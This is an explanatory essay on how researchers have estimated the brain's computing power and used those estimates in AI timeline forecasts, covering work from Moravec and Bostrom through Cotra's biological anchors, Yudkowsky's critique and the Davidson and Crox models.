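Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, used Moravec's 10^14 as a lower figure and worked out a higher one by counting signals. He took 10^11 neurons with 5,000 synapses each, an average of 100 signals per second at every synapse, and five bits per signal:

10^11 × 5,000 × 100 × 5 = 2.5 × 10^17

He rounded this to 10^17 operations per second and thought the true figure could be much lower but not much higher. Large groups of neurons often have to fire together to stand out from the noise, so many of the signals may duplicate one another. He thought the retina was, if anything, less redundant than the cortex, which would make Moravec's total too high. Moravec also accepted that possibility.

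The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10^12 operations per second. Bostrom expected supercomputers to reach 10^14 in 2004 if their speed doubled every year, or in 2008 if it doubled every 18 months. At the same rates, they would reach 10^17 in 2015 or 2024. He allowed up to ten more years before AI researchers could use such machines, and offered 2012 as a "wild guess" for when neuroscientists would know enough about the brain's basic principles. His hardware dates were quite accurate. IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10^14 by October 2005, and Fugaku was past 10^17 in 2020. In 2008 he added that he put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50%.

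The weakest number in the higher estimate is the firing rate of 100 signals per second. Carlsmith cites a 2003 calculation by Peter Lennie of how much energy a spike uses. If neurons in the cortex averaged even 1.8 spikes per second, they would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. At one spike per second, Bostrom's figure falls to 2.5 × 10^15. If each signal also counts as one operation instead of five, it falls to 5 × 10^14, only five times Moravec's estimate. Most of the gap that Bostrom attributed to redundancy therefore came from the firing rate.

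### What Kurzweil took from Moravec

Ray Kurzweil also started by counting signals. In 1999 he multiplied 10^11 neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection to get 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) he added Moravec's method, but applied it to other parts of the brain. Lloyd Watts had written programs that locate sounds as the early stages of hearing do, and scaling these up gave 10^14 calculations per second for the whole brain. Researchers at the University of Texas had simulated 10,000 neurons of the cerebellum with about 10^8 calculations per second, or 10,000 per neuron, which gave 10^15 for the whole brain.

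The hearing estimate partly addresses Sandberg's complaint that the retina was a poor sample, and in 2005 Bostrom counted it as support for Moravec. But early hearing is also a sensory task that uses many similar circuits, so it may be unrepresentative in the same way.

Kurzweil settled on 10^16, ten to a hundred times more than his samples suggested. In a passage quoted by Grace (2015), he expected this to be enough "for functional emulation of human intelligence", though the Foresight Institute essay treats it as the power needed to copy a brain neuron by neuron. Moravec had only one threshold, but Kurzweil set a second, 10^19, for a simulation that reproduced a particular person's personality. The second figure is higher because he allowed 1,000 calculations per signal for the way inputs interact in a neuron's dendrites.

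In 2012 he made a new estimate based on units of the neocortex that he called pattern recognisers. He assumed that each needed 3,000 calculations per cycle and ran 100 cycles per second. His total was 10^14 calculations per second, which implies about 300 million recognisers. This was lower than his earlier estimate and matched Moravec's, but it depends on these units existing and on 3,000 calculations being enough for each.

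### Eleven levels of detail

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, asked what it would take to scan a particular brain and run a copy of it. They listed eleven levels of detail, from whole functional modules down to quantum interactions between molecules. For most levels, they estimated the computing power needed by multiplying the number of items the program must track, the operations per item in each time step, and the number of steps per second. The table shows six of the levels. The dates are when a $1 million machine would be fast enough, first if prices followed the trend for supercomputers and then if they followed the slower trend for ordinary computers.

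| Level | What the program tracks | Items × operations × steps | FLOP/s | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^13 × 1 × 10^2 | 10^15 | 2008 or 2023 |
| 4 | Firing of individual neurons | 10^15 × 10 × 10^3 | 10^18 | 2019 or 2042 |
| 5 | Voltages and currents in small compartments of each cell | 10^15 × 10^3 × 10^4 | 10^22 | 2033 or 2068 |
| 6 | Level 5 plus concentrations of small molecules | 10^18 × 10^3 × 10^4 | 10^25 | 2044 or 2087 |
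| 7 | Level 6 plus proteins and gene activity | 10^19 × 10^3 × 10^4 | 10^26 | 2048 or 2093 |
| 10 | Individual molecules | 10^25 × 10^3 × 10^15 | 10^43 | 2111 or 2201 |

The numbers on level 4 actually multiply to 10^19, as Carlsmith noticed, which would delay that level by four to six years. The level 5 figure may be generous. The Blue Brain project, which started in 2005, planned to simulate 10,000 detailed neurons in real time at 2.28 × 10^13 FLOP/s. For 10^11 neurons, that comes to about 2 × 10^20, a fiftieth of the level 5 estimate. (Bostrom wrote 2 × 10^19, which fits a brain of only 10^10 neurons.)

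A more detailed model needs more computing power but less understanding of the brain. Physicists know how molecules move, but hardly anyone can say what a given region of the cortex computes. A team that understood the brain poorly might therefore have to start with a detailed model and simplify it later.

Brain emulation only works if the brain has what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, meaning that events on a small scale affect the larger scale only in ways a simple rule can summarise. Computers have this property, so someone emulating an old computer can work with its bits and ignore the currents in its circuits. Turbulent fluids lack it because small eddies change the large ones. Sandberg and Bostrom thought emulation would be infeasible if the brain were like a turbulent fluid at every scale.

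Nobody knew how much detail a brain emulation would need, so Sandberg and Bostrom asked the participants in their 2007 workshop. "Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap" lists thirteen participants, including Merkle, Freitas and Hanson. Most seemed to favour levels 4 to 6, two hoped that less detail would be enough, and two thought early emulations might need levels 8 or 9. The Future of Humanity Institute later built a forecasting model that draws the required level at random. The institute said it centred the draw near level 5, detailed electrophysiology, because of what the workshop had concluded.

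An informal poll is a weak basis for settling a difference of seven orders of magnitude. Randal Koene, who had attended the workshop, complained in *Randal A Koene on Whole Brain Emulation* (2014), an interview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that the report was not really a roadmap because it dealt almost entirely with scanning the brain's structure. It did not explicitly address how to work out what an unknown component does from its behaviour, and Koene thought the choice of level depended on that.

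### Counting connections instead of arithmetic

A supercomputer often spends more time moving data than doing arithmetic. AI Impacts (2015), a research project on forecasting AI, therefore compared brains and computers by how fast they move information internally. It used traversed edges per second (TEPS), the rate at which a computer can follow the connections in a large network.

Each spike that crosses a synapse counts as one traversed edge. With 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses and 0.1 to 2 spikes per second, the brain's rate is between 1.8 × 10^13 and 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS. Bostrom made the same kind of count with a much higher firing rate. The range includes Moravec's 10^14.

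Bostrom then counted a few operations for each signal, but AI Impacts looked at real computers and found that they managed only about one traversed edge per second for every 500 or 600 FLOP/s of rated speed. At that ratio, a computer that communicates as much as a brain would be rated at about 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. AI Impacts presented this as the brain's own performance if its ratio were the same, and admitted that it had not investigated whether it is. The figure makes more sense as the size of computer needed in 2015 to match the brain's communication, because it would fall if engineers built computers with better connections between processors, even though the brain would be the same.

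Grace, who worked on the project, showed how much these disagreements matter financially by calculating the hourly cost of hardware matching each estimate. At 2015 prices, Moravec's estimate came to about $3 an hour and Kurzweil's 10^16 to $1,000. Sandberg and Bostrom's levels 4, 5 and 6 came to $100,000, $1 billion and $1 trillion. At the same prices, the communication estimate comes to between $900 and $34,000. If Moravec was right, hardware matching the brain had been cheaper than a $100-an-hour worker since about 2009.

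### Carlsmith's four methods

Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts and used four methods to estimate how many FLOP/s would be enough to do everything the brain does. He gave the most weight to the mechanistic method, which adds up the computation needed to model the brain's cells.

Carlsmith reasoned that what happens inside a neuron matters only if it changes the signals the neuron sends to other cells, so a program that reproduces those signals can ignore the rest. With 10^14 to 10^15 synapses and neurons firing 0.1 to 1 times per second, 10^13 to 10^15 signals cross synapses each second. The simplest model uses one operation per signal, to add the synaptic weight to the receiving cell's voltage. Carlsmith allowed up to 100 operations per signal to cover complications such as the way the voltage rises and fades, and a similar number for learning. This gives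 a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

The program must also decide when each neuron fires. The brain has thousands of times fewer neurons than synapses, but the program may have to make this decision a thousand times per second for every neuron, while an average synapse receives at most about one spike per second. The computing power required for 10^11 neurons depends on the model. The simple rule used in artificial neural networks needs about 10^13 FLOP/s, a model by Izhikevich needs 10^15, and the Hodgkin-Huxley equations, which describe the currents through a cell's membrane, need 10^17. Carlsmith thought the Hodgkin-Huxley equations were more detailed than the task required.

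He expected the brain's other signals to add little. For example, there are about as many glial cells as neurons, but by one estimate each uses only 3% as much energy as a neuron.

The range depends on counting operations at a synapse only when a spike arrives. A program that updates every synapse each millisecond needs 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s, even at one operation per update. This difference in programming explains most of the gap between Carlsmith's estimate and Sandberg and Bostrom's level 4, which are based on much the same assumptions about the brain.

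Counting parts can also greatly overstate what a machine does. Carlsmith tried the method on the V100 graphics processor, which has 2 × 10^10 transistors and runs at about 10^9 cycles per second. Counting one operation per transistor per cycle gives 2 × 10^19 operations per second, but the chip performs only 10^14 FLOP/s, so the method overestimates by a factor of 200,000. Because synapses are not transistors, the example can't show how large the error is for a brain, but it does show that someone who doesn't know how a machine works may easily count at the wrong level.

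The functional method is Moravec's. Multiplying his figure for the retina by Carlsmith's scaling factors of 1,000 to a million gives 10^12 to 10^15 for the brain.

The figure for the retina is no more certain than the scaling factor. Researchers have since trained neural networks to predict the spikes of real retinal cells, and the ones Carlsmith examined need at least about 10^7 FLOP/s per cell. At that rate, the million cells that feed the optic nerve would need 10^13 FLOP/s, ten thousand times Moravec's figure, and the same scaling factors would give 10^16 to 10^19 FLOP/s for the whole brain. Carlsmith treated this as very weak evidence. Much simpler models come close to the same accuracy. In results that Markus Meister presented in 2016, one model's predictions had an 80% correlation with a cell's response to a film, while the cell's own responses to repeated showings had a correlation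 of 85 to 90%.

Artificial systems now do some of the work of other brain regions too. In 2019 Eric Drexler compared the brain with Google's image-recognition and translation networks and with a speech recogniser, and concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s probably equals or exceeds the brain's capacity. Carlsmith took estimates from the visual cortex as weak evidence that his own range was not far too low.

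The limit method uses the brain's energy consumption to calculate a ceiling on its computing power. Under Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, which depends on temperature. In 2016 Sandberg took this minimum to be 1.3 × 10^-21 joules and divided the brain's 20 watts by it to get a ceiling of 1.6 × 10^22 irreversible operations per second. The minimum at body temperature is closer to 3 × 10^-21 joules, so the ceiling should be about 7 × 10^21.

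The ceiling applies to the brain but not necessarily to a computer that does the same job, since a less efficient method could need more operations. Carlsmith did not think the argument conclusive, though several experts were confident of it. The brain probably operates far below the ceiling. Simon Laughlin and colleagues estimated in 1998 that neurons and synapses use 10^5 to 10^8 times the theoretical minimum energy. Dividing the ceiling by those factors leaves roughly 10^14 to 10^17, close to Carlsmith's mechanistic range, although erasing a bit is a much smaller step than a floating-point operation.

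The communication method covers estimates like the one from AI Impacts. Carlsmith had not checked these estimates and included the method mainly to encourage others to work on it.

Carlsmith's best guess for the type of brain model he had studied most was about 10^15 FLOP/s. He explained that he did not derive the range of 10^13 to 10^17 independently from synapses, firing and learning, so it has less support than it appears to. He started from one operation per signal and then checked how many complications another factor of 10 or 100 would cover. He also warned that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have been unusually sympathetic to low figures.

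### How complicated is one neuron?

The most important evidence for a higher figure concerns single cells. David Beniaguev and colleagues (2020) took a detailed computer model of a pyramidal cell, a common type of neuron in the cortex, and trained artificial neural networks to predict its output from its inputs. They needed a network with seven layers of 128 channels each to predict the cell's voltage and spikes to the millisecond. When they removed NMDA receptors from the cell model, a network with one hidden layer was enough. The response of NMDA receptors depends on the local voltage, so inputs that arrive close together on a dendrite affect one another.

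Carlsmith calculated that the seven-layer network performs about 10 million multiplications and as many additions per millisecond, or 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s. For 10^11 neurons, the total is 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, which is 20,000 times the top of his range.

The result may reflect the network more than the cell. Predicting a hurricane takes enormous computing power, but a hurricane could not do a computer's other work. The energy limit also supports this interpretation. At 2 × 10^21 operations per second, the brain would be within a factor of four of the limit even if each operation erased only one bit. Beniaguev and colleagues thought a smaller network might be enough. In 2003, Panayiota Poirazi and colleagues had explained 94% of the variation in another detailed model's output with a two-layer network, although they were not trying to predict the output at every millisecond.

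The shape of a neuron may also limit how much computation its dendrites can add. Suppose a cell sums 1,000 inputs and then applies one nonlinear step that takes 10 operations, for a total of 1,010. If ten branches each sum 100 inputs and apply their own nonlinear step before the cell combines the results, the total rises to only 1,120. Dario Amodei, an adviser on the report who later co-founded Anthropic, argued that a branching tree cannot have more nonlinear steps than inputs, so the increase is at most about elevenfold. This limit depends on the program handling every input at every step. If it counts only the spikes, as Carlsmith's estimate does, dendrites could increase the total by a factor of 100 or more.

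As a direct test, Beniaguev and colleagues proposed training a living pyramidal cell to do something a seven-layer network can do, such as recognise handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence for the higher figure. Christiano was very sceptical that a single neuron could learn this.

A working emulation of a small animal would provide better evidence than any of these arguments. Researchers could remove details from it one at a time until it stopped behaving normally, which would show what level of detail is enough. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025), begun by Maximilian Schons and Isaak Freeman as an update to the 2008 roadmap, counts fewer than 500 people in the world working on brain emulation. In *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, Schons acknowledges critics' complaint that there is still no convincing digital worm.

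### Facts and definitions

The table lists the main estimates in order of date.

| Author | Year | Method | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 1988 | Retina, scaled up | 10^13 |
| Merkle | 1989 | Signals at synapses | 10^16 |
| Moravec | 1998 | Retina, scaled up by volume | 10^14 |
| Bostrom | 1998 | Signals at synapses | 10^17 |
| Kurzweil | 1999 | Signals at synapses | 2 × 10^16 |
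| Kurzweil | 2005 | Human intelligence, by function | 10^16 |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | A particular personality | 10^19 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | 2008 | Emulation, levels 4 to 6 | 10^18 to 10^25 |
| Kurzweil | 2012 | Pattern recognisers | 10^14 |
| AI Impacts | 2015 | Communication | 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 |
| Sandberg | 2016 | Energy limit | at most 1.6 × 10^22 |
| Drexler | 2019 | Deep-learning systems | 10^15 |
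| Carlsmith | 2020 | Cell signalling | 10^13 to 10^17 |
| Beniaguev, scaled up by Carlsmith | 2020 | Network imitating one neuron | 2 × 10^21 |

Some of the disagreement is about facts that neuroscientists can measure. Different assumptions about the average firing rate account for a factor of about 100 between Bostrom's and Carlsmith's estimates, and the evidence favours Carlsmith's rate. What dendrites do is also a question of fact, but it is much harder to settle.

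Kurzweil's 10^16 and 10^19 are compatible, because a machine could be as intelligent as a person without being a copy of anyone. The same distinction makes the 2008 workshop's poll a poor guide to what AI requires. John Fiala, who suggested the levels, thought an emulation would need at least level 4 to capture what is specific to one person's brain, and an AI doesn't need to capture that.

The two figures for the retina involve both kinds of disagreement. Moravec estimated the computing needed to find edges and motion, while the later networks had to predict individual spikes. Each figure may be right for its own task. Which task matters is a question of fact, because it depends on whether the rest of the brain uses the extra detail in the spikes.

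Carlsmith distinguishes several meanings of computing power "equivalent" to the brain's. It could mean the power needed to do the brain's tasks by any method, by a brain-like method, or by a method that engineers could actually find. Forecasters most need to know the last of these. Moravec's estimate of 10^14 operations per second assumes programs that efficiently replace groups of a thousand neurons. Bostrom had already noted in 1998 that people might discover how to write such programs only after building a whole brain neuron by neuron. The first human-level machine would then need about 10^17 operations per second, even if later ones could run on 10^14.

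Measurements of the brain cannot show which methods people will find for building intelligent machines. In machine learning, developers find a method largely by training a system, which takes far more computation than running it once. Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra used his estimates of the brain's computing power to work out how much computation the training would take.

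## From running a brain to training a machine, 2020 to 2026

Moravec had estimated only the computing power needed to run a mind, not the computation needed to produce one. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated that a machine-learning model capable of transforming the economy would need about 10^16 operations for each second of thinking at human speed. Eight H100 GPUs can perform nearly that many operations per second. Training the same model would take them about 40 million years, even with one of the approaches Cotra considered that needed less computation.

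TAI stands for transformative AI, by which Cotra meant AI with at least as much effect on the world as the Industrial Revolution, enough to make the economy grow about ten times as fast. She worked for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research. She released the report as a draft and warned in the announcement, *Draft report on AI timelines*, that the particular numbers were "very much in flux".

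Cotra changed the first two premises of the brain-scale argument. She replaced the brain's speed with training compute, the total computation used to make a model learn. She also dropped Moravec's test of a $1,000 machine. A company has to train a model only once and can then run as many copies as it likes, so the forecast date depends on when somebody can afford one very large training run.

### A formula for training

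A neural network contains parameters, adjustable numbers that play roughly the part of synaptic weights. A training program gives the network a task, checks the result, changes the parameters slightly and repeats this many times. Cotra multiplied the cost of each trial by the number of trials:

training compute = F × H × K × P^α

F is the computation the model does per subjective second. A subjective second is the time the model takes to process as much material as a person would in one second, which for reading is three or four words. H is the effective horizon length, the number of subjective seconds that pass before the trainer can tell whether a change made the model better or worse. P is the number of parameters, and K × P^α is the number of trials a model of that size needs.

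Cotra set F at 10^16, ten times her central estimate of the brain's speed, because she expected engineers' designs to be less efficient than nature's. Existing networks performed 1 to 100 operations per parameter for each input, and she thought 0.1 to 10 inputs a second would match human speed. That implies between 10^13 and 10^17 parameters. She centred her estimate on 3 × 10^14, slightly below the number of synapses in the brain. From the behaviour of existing networks, she estimated K at about 1,700 and α at about 0.8, so a model with ten times the parameters needs about six times as many trials.

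With a horizon of 32 seconds, these central values give

10^16 × 32 × 1,700 × (3 × 10^14)^0.8 ≈ 2 × 10^32 FLOP.

Cotra's own median for short horizons, which she got by combining a range of probabilities for every term, is 10^31.

The brain's speed, F, affects the estimate of training compute twice, because a model that does more computation per trial usually has more parameters and so also needs more trials. A tenfold error in F becomes nearly a hundredfold error in training compute. Carlsmith's range for the brain, 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, spans four orders of magnitude, so the resulting range for training compute spans about seven.

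### Seconds or years

Cotra's largest source of uncertainty was the horizon length, which is how long it takes to get feedback on a model's performance. Feedback is immediate when a model predicts the next word of a text, but it might take years when a model learns to run a company.

Cotra suspected that long horizons might be necessary because existing programs learn so slowly. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft, trained on 400,000 subjective years of play, while a human professional needs a few years. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 was trained on the equivalent of 3,000 years of text and was still much less useful than a person in almost any job involving language. Cotra thought a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do. She did not expect researchers to write such a learning method by hand, so training would have to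 produce it. Evolution produced one through selection among animals whose generations lasted months or years, and it may take that long to see which of two learners is better.

She also gave reasons to expect shorter horizons. A model can imitate experts, or a human overseer can reward steps whose benefits come much later, as parents reward children for doing homework. A model might also learn short steps of reasoning and chain them together. OpenAI's program for the game Dota 2 played strongly with a horizon of about two minutes, although a match lasts about twenty minutes.

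Most training would probably mix horizons, and Cotra calculated how much the mixture matters. Suppose a fraction *q* of the trials teaches one-second skills, the same fraction of the remainder teaches ten-second skills, and so on up to a billion seconds. The average horizon is 15 minutes if *q* is 0.8 and 4.4 years if *q* is 0.2. Training compute is proportional to the horizon, so the second mixture needs about 150,000 times as much as the first, and nobody had measured *q*.

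### Lifetimes, genomes and worms

Cotra called her starting points biological anchors, meaning quantities from biology used to guess what AI requires. She used neural networks with short, medium and long horizons, and three other anchors.

The lifetime anchor compares training a machine with a person growing up. Cotra assumed that people reach peak productivity after about 32 years, or 10^9 seconds. At 10^15 FLOP/s, a brain does 10^24 FLOP in that time, only about ten times what DeepMind used to train AlphaStar. Cotra multiplied this by a thousand, partly because existing programs need far more experience than a person and partly because evolution has given babies some knowledge. She then excluded amounts of computation that companies had already used without transformative results, and gave less weight to amounts up to 10^27 FLOP, since a profitable company could have bought that much. This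 raised the median to 10^28 FLOP. The argument from profit is reasonable but not conclusive, because a company won't pay for that much computation if it doesn't know the opportunity exists.

For the evolution anchor, Cotra added up the computation of every nervous system since the first neurons evolved about 10^16 seconds ago. She assumed that 10^21 animals were alive at any time and that the average one performed about 10^4 FLOP/s, as much as a nematode worm.

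10^16 × 10^21 × 10^4 = 10^41 FLOP

She thought engineers could easily improve on evolution, but left the figure unchanged to make up for things she had omitted. One large omission is the computation needed to simulate a world for the worms to live in, which anyone rerunning evolution on a computer would have to do.

The genome anchor starts from the fact that evolution searched among genomes, which are much smaller than brains. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes, so Cotra supposed a model with 7.5 × 10^8 parameters, trained with horizons of years. The anchor's median is 3 × 10^33 FLOP. She doubted that researchers could design a network with so few parameters that did so much computation per parameter. She also had some evidence against the anchor. By her formula, training a model somewhat smaller than a mouse's brain to master new video games as fast as a person would cost about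 $200 million. If only the size of the genome mattered, the training would cost less than $3 million, and somebody would probably have done it by 2020.

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, published a summary of the report in 2022 that lists the weight Cotra gave each anchor. The medians below are from the report itself. (The summary gives 10^32 for short horizons and 10^37 for long ones.)

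| Anchor | Median training compute, FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, horizon of 1 second to 17 minutes | 10^31 | 15% |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, 12 days to 32 years | 10^38 | 20% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |

Cotra reserved the remaining 10% for the possibility that all the anchors were much too low. The anchors' medians span a factor of 10^13, more than the range of estimates for the brain's speed.

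### From a requirement to a date

All these amounts are for the algorithms of 2020. To turn them into dates, Cotra projected three trends. Every two to three years, better algorithms would halve the computation needed. The price of computation would halve every 2.5 years and level off after falling a millionfold. Spending on the largest training run would rise quickly until 2025 and then double every two years, up to 1% of the output of the world's largest economy.

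Her model gave a 10% chance that someone could afford to train a transformative model by 2031, 50% by 2052 and about 78% by 2100. She rounded the median to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

If growth is steady, a simple formula gives the waiting time:

years = log(required ÷ available) ÷ log(yearly growth)

"Available" means the largest training run so far, and "yearly growth" combines all three trends. GPT-3 took about 10^23 FLOP, so if transformative AI takes 10^35 FLOP, the gap is twelve orders of magnitude. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Scott Alexander of the blog Astral Codex Ten put the growth forecasters had expected at a factor of 3.6 a year and the actual growth at a factor of 10.7.

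12 ÷ log 3.6 = 12 ÷ 0.556 ≈ 22 years

12 ÷ log 10.7 = 12 ÷ 1.029 ≈ 12 years

Starting in 2020, the first rate leads to 2042 and the second to 2032. Both are earlier than Cotra's 2052, partly because growth of 3.6 times a year is too fast for the later part of her forecast. After 2025, her trends multiply to only about 2.5 times a year. At that rate, covering twelve orders of magnitude takes 30 years, which gives 2050. The close match with 2052 is partly luck, since she expected faster growth at first and limits later on.

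The next table applies all three rates to the median for each anchor, starting from 10^23 FLOP.

| Anchor | Years at 2.5× | Years at 3.6× | Years at 10.7× |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 13 | 9 | 5 |
| Short horizon | 20 | 14 | 8 |
| Genome | 26 | 19 | 10 |
| Medium horizon | 29 | 21 | 11 |
| Long horizon | 38 | 27 | 15 |
| Evolution | 45 | 32 | 17 |

The faster computing grows, the less it matters which anchor is right. The forecasts for short and long horizons differ by about 18 years at the slowest growth rate and seven at the fastest.

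### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky attacked Cotra's report in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, which also contains his disputed account of *Mind Children*. He thought she had repeated Moravec's mistake with more elaborate numbers. His argument has four premises.

1. The arrival of human-level AI depends on how much computing people have, how much they know about building minds, and how much computing a mind takes at each level of knowledge.
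2. Forecasters can chart only the computing. They can hardly measure the knowledge, and know almost nothing about how it changes the amount of computing required.
3. The brain's consumption could fill this gap only if machines used computation in much the same way as brains.
4. They do not.

He concluded that matching the brain's consumption predicts nothing about when AI will arrive. A brain also runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would expect human-level AI in the year engineers learn to supply a computer with 20 watts.

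The first two premises are hard to dispute. Cotra did try to allow for knowledge, by setting a requirement for 2020 algorithms and lowering it every year. But in *Open Thread 422*, Alexander passed on a problem that the commenter David Schneider-Joseph had found with the starting year. Cotra had judged how far engineers' designs fall short of the brain by comparing dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. These comparisons have very little to do with machine learning in 2020 and would have given much the same answer in 2000 or 2040, so they can't show that improvements should be counted from 2020. If the same requirement had applied to the algorithms of 2000, halving it every 2.5 years would have made it 256 times smaller by 2020.

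Yudkowsky supports the fourth premise with differences that von Neumann had already pointed out. A brain uses many slow, noisy parts at once, while a chip uses fewer, faster and more precise ones. In the time it takes to recognise something, a brain can do no more than about 100 steps in a row, while a chip can do a billion steps a second. Some jobs that need few resources on a chip would therefore need a great many in a brain.

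These differences matter less for the machines Cotra had in mind. Like a brain, a large neural network does most of its work in parallel. GPT-3 passes each piece of text through 96 layers, close to the brain's 100 steps. The network still differs from a brain, but it does not use the chip's advantage in the way Yudkowsky describes.

He also points out that the brain uses about half a million times as much energy as physics requires for its computation. Since general intelligence evolved much more recently than neurons, he expects the brain's software to be inefficient too, well below 1% of the best possible efficiency. The energy figure is weak evidence for that, because cells waste energy by pumping ions in and out, and they could do so whether the brain's methods of reasoning were good or bad.

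Even if Yudkowsky is right that the brain is inefficient, this would mean that it uses more computation than a good engineer would need, just as Carlsmith's old bridge has more bricks than it needs. A poor engineer might still need far more than the brain uses. Yudkowsky's premises show only that an estimate of the brain's computing power can't by itself predict when machine intelligence will arrive, not, as he concludes, that the estimate is uninformative.

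The comparison with electricity has a similar weakness. More watts don't make a computer cleverer unless it does more with them, whereas neural networks have improved quite regularly as developers increased training compute. Computation is therefore a better basis for forecasts than power. Yudkowsky could still fairly reply that regular improvement doesn't show how much training compute corresponds to human ability.

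### A bound or a best guess

Holden Karnofsky, who helped to run Open Philanthropy, answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of the critique concerned assumptions Cotra had explicitly not made. Cotra asked when developers could afford to train one giant network with the methods of 2020, in case nobody found anything cheaper. She was not predicting that they would do it that way. Epoch AI's summary describes the result as something like a "soft upper bound" on the date.

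Karnofsky, in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, agreed with most of the specific complaints he had heard about the method but still found it useful. Treating the estimate as a bound is a good answer to half of Yudkowsky's argument, because if engineers can build a mind with less computation than nature used, AI will come sooner than the bound without disproving it. It is a weaker answer to the other half. If nobody knows how to set up the training, a company could buy all the computation on Cotra's list and get nothing useful. The evolution anchor partly answers this worry, since evolution produced intelligence without any understanding of it, but only if somebody can also supply a suitable environment.

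Cotra published 2050 as her median, the year by which the chance of transformative AI reached about one half. If 2050 was really a soft upper bound, her best guess should have been earlier. Otherwise, Yudkowsky was entitled to criticise 2050 as her best guess.

Shulman and Christiano, who had also disputed Yudkowsky's reading of *Mind Children*, defended forecasting from computing power by asking for a rival method that did better. That is a fair demand from anyone who has to decide how to spend a foundation's money, because they must decide even if they refuse to forecast. But the lack of a better method doesn't make a calculation reliable when its main input is unknown. If all the available methods are bad, the right response may be to give a very wide range of dates.

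Yudkowsky offered no forecasting method, but he predicted AI before 2050, because if existing methods would take that long, researchers would probably discover better ones first. Alexander judged that this reasoning had held up, although he thought AI was arriving sooner because existing methods had paid off quickly, not because a new kind had replaced them. He counted one significant change, in 2024, when developers got better results by letting models compute for longer before answering, but he thought it too small to refute Cotra. The change does weaken her separation of training from running, since a model's ability now depends partly on how much computation its user pays for.

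### Davidson adds feedback

In 2023 Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, published a model whose growth rates, unlike Cotra's, change when AI becomes useful for research. In the model, AI systems gradually take over the tasks involved in designing chips and algorithms, which speeds up progress in both and produces better AI systems. Investment also surges once companies see how much money advanced AI could make.

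Davidson measured progress in effective compute, the computation used in training multiplied by the improvement in algorithms. He assumed that training a system able to do every economic task would take 10^36 FLOP with 2022 algorithms, which is between Cotra's medium-horizon and long-horizon medians. A system able to do 20% of tasks, weighted by their economic value, would need 10,000 times less. If effective compute grew 2.5-fold a year, closing that gap would take ten years. In Davidson's main scenario, the feedback shortened this to about three and a half years.

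Davidson's model put full automation around 2040. Alexander, comparing medians, says the feedback moved the date from 2053 to 2043. Most of the wait in Davidson's forecast comes before AI can contribute much to research, so the forecast still depended heavily on the final requirement and the rate of growth in the early years, as Cotra's did.

### What Crox changed

In 2025 John Crox checked Davidson's inputs against figures that Epoch AI had since collected. He found that effective compute was growing about 12-fold a year, compared with about 2.5-fold in the original model. The computation used in the largest training runs was growing four- to fivefold a year, and algorithms were becoming three times as efficient each year.

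Alexander used Crox's review to explain what had gone wrong with Cotra's forecast. He found that Cotra and Davidson had been quite close on spending and the price of computation, but had ignored that companies were also training each model for longer. Their worst error was in algorithmic progress, which they had put at about 1.3 times a year instead of 3.

With a gap of twelve orders of magnitude and Alexander's starting rate of 3.6, correcting only the algorithmic term reduces the wait from 22 years to 13, while correcting everything else reduces it only to 18.

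Cotra had written that she spent the least time on this part of the model. Her main source was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who measured how much computation it took to match AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. By 2019 it took 44 times less, which means the amount needed halved every 16 months, or fell by a factor of about 1.7 a year. Cotra assumed slower progress because researchers can aim directly at a narrow benchmark but not at transformative AI. Measured in orders of magnitude, her caution accounts for only about a third of the error, and the rest came from the study's own estimate. Alexander attributes this to AlexNet's performance having become easy to match, with few improvements left to find, while progress on harder tasks was faster.

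The newer figure also has problems. Gundlach and colleagues found that much of the measured gain from better algorithms appears only in very large models. If so, the formula is wrong to assume that better algorithms multiply the value of any amount of computation by the same factor, and part of the threefold yearly gain would disappear if training runs stopped growing.

Alexander writes that Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model and got a date of 2030. In the review itself, Crox also replaced the training requirement, and that change had a larger effect. He guessed that the best systems of late 2024, at about 10^27 FLOP of effective compute, could do 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. Davidson assumed that getting from 1% to 100% takes six orders of magnitude more compute, so Crox calculated that full automation would need about 2 × 10^32 FLOP instead of 10^36.

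| Change to Davidson's model | Full automation |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Faster growth only | late 2034 |
| Lower requirement only | 2032 |
| Both | late 2028 |

Crox then allowed for slower growth, since by about 2030 the data centres for the largest models would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. His central scenario was 2027 or 2028, his conservative one was 2035, and his average was 2030. In his aggressive scenario, AI would be able to do every task by the end of 2026, but no publicly known system could do that by early December.

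The lower requirement comes from a guess about what existing AI could do, with no reference to brains, genomes or worms. The guess is not much firmer than Cotra's, since Crox thought anything from 1% to 10% was plausible and admitted that the range was hard to support with evidence. The 2030 forecast cannot be used to validate the biological anchors, because Crox reached it by discarding the requirement derived from them. With faster growth and the old requirement, the model still gave 2034.

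### Testing an anchor

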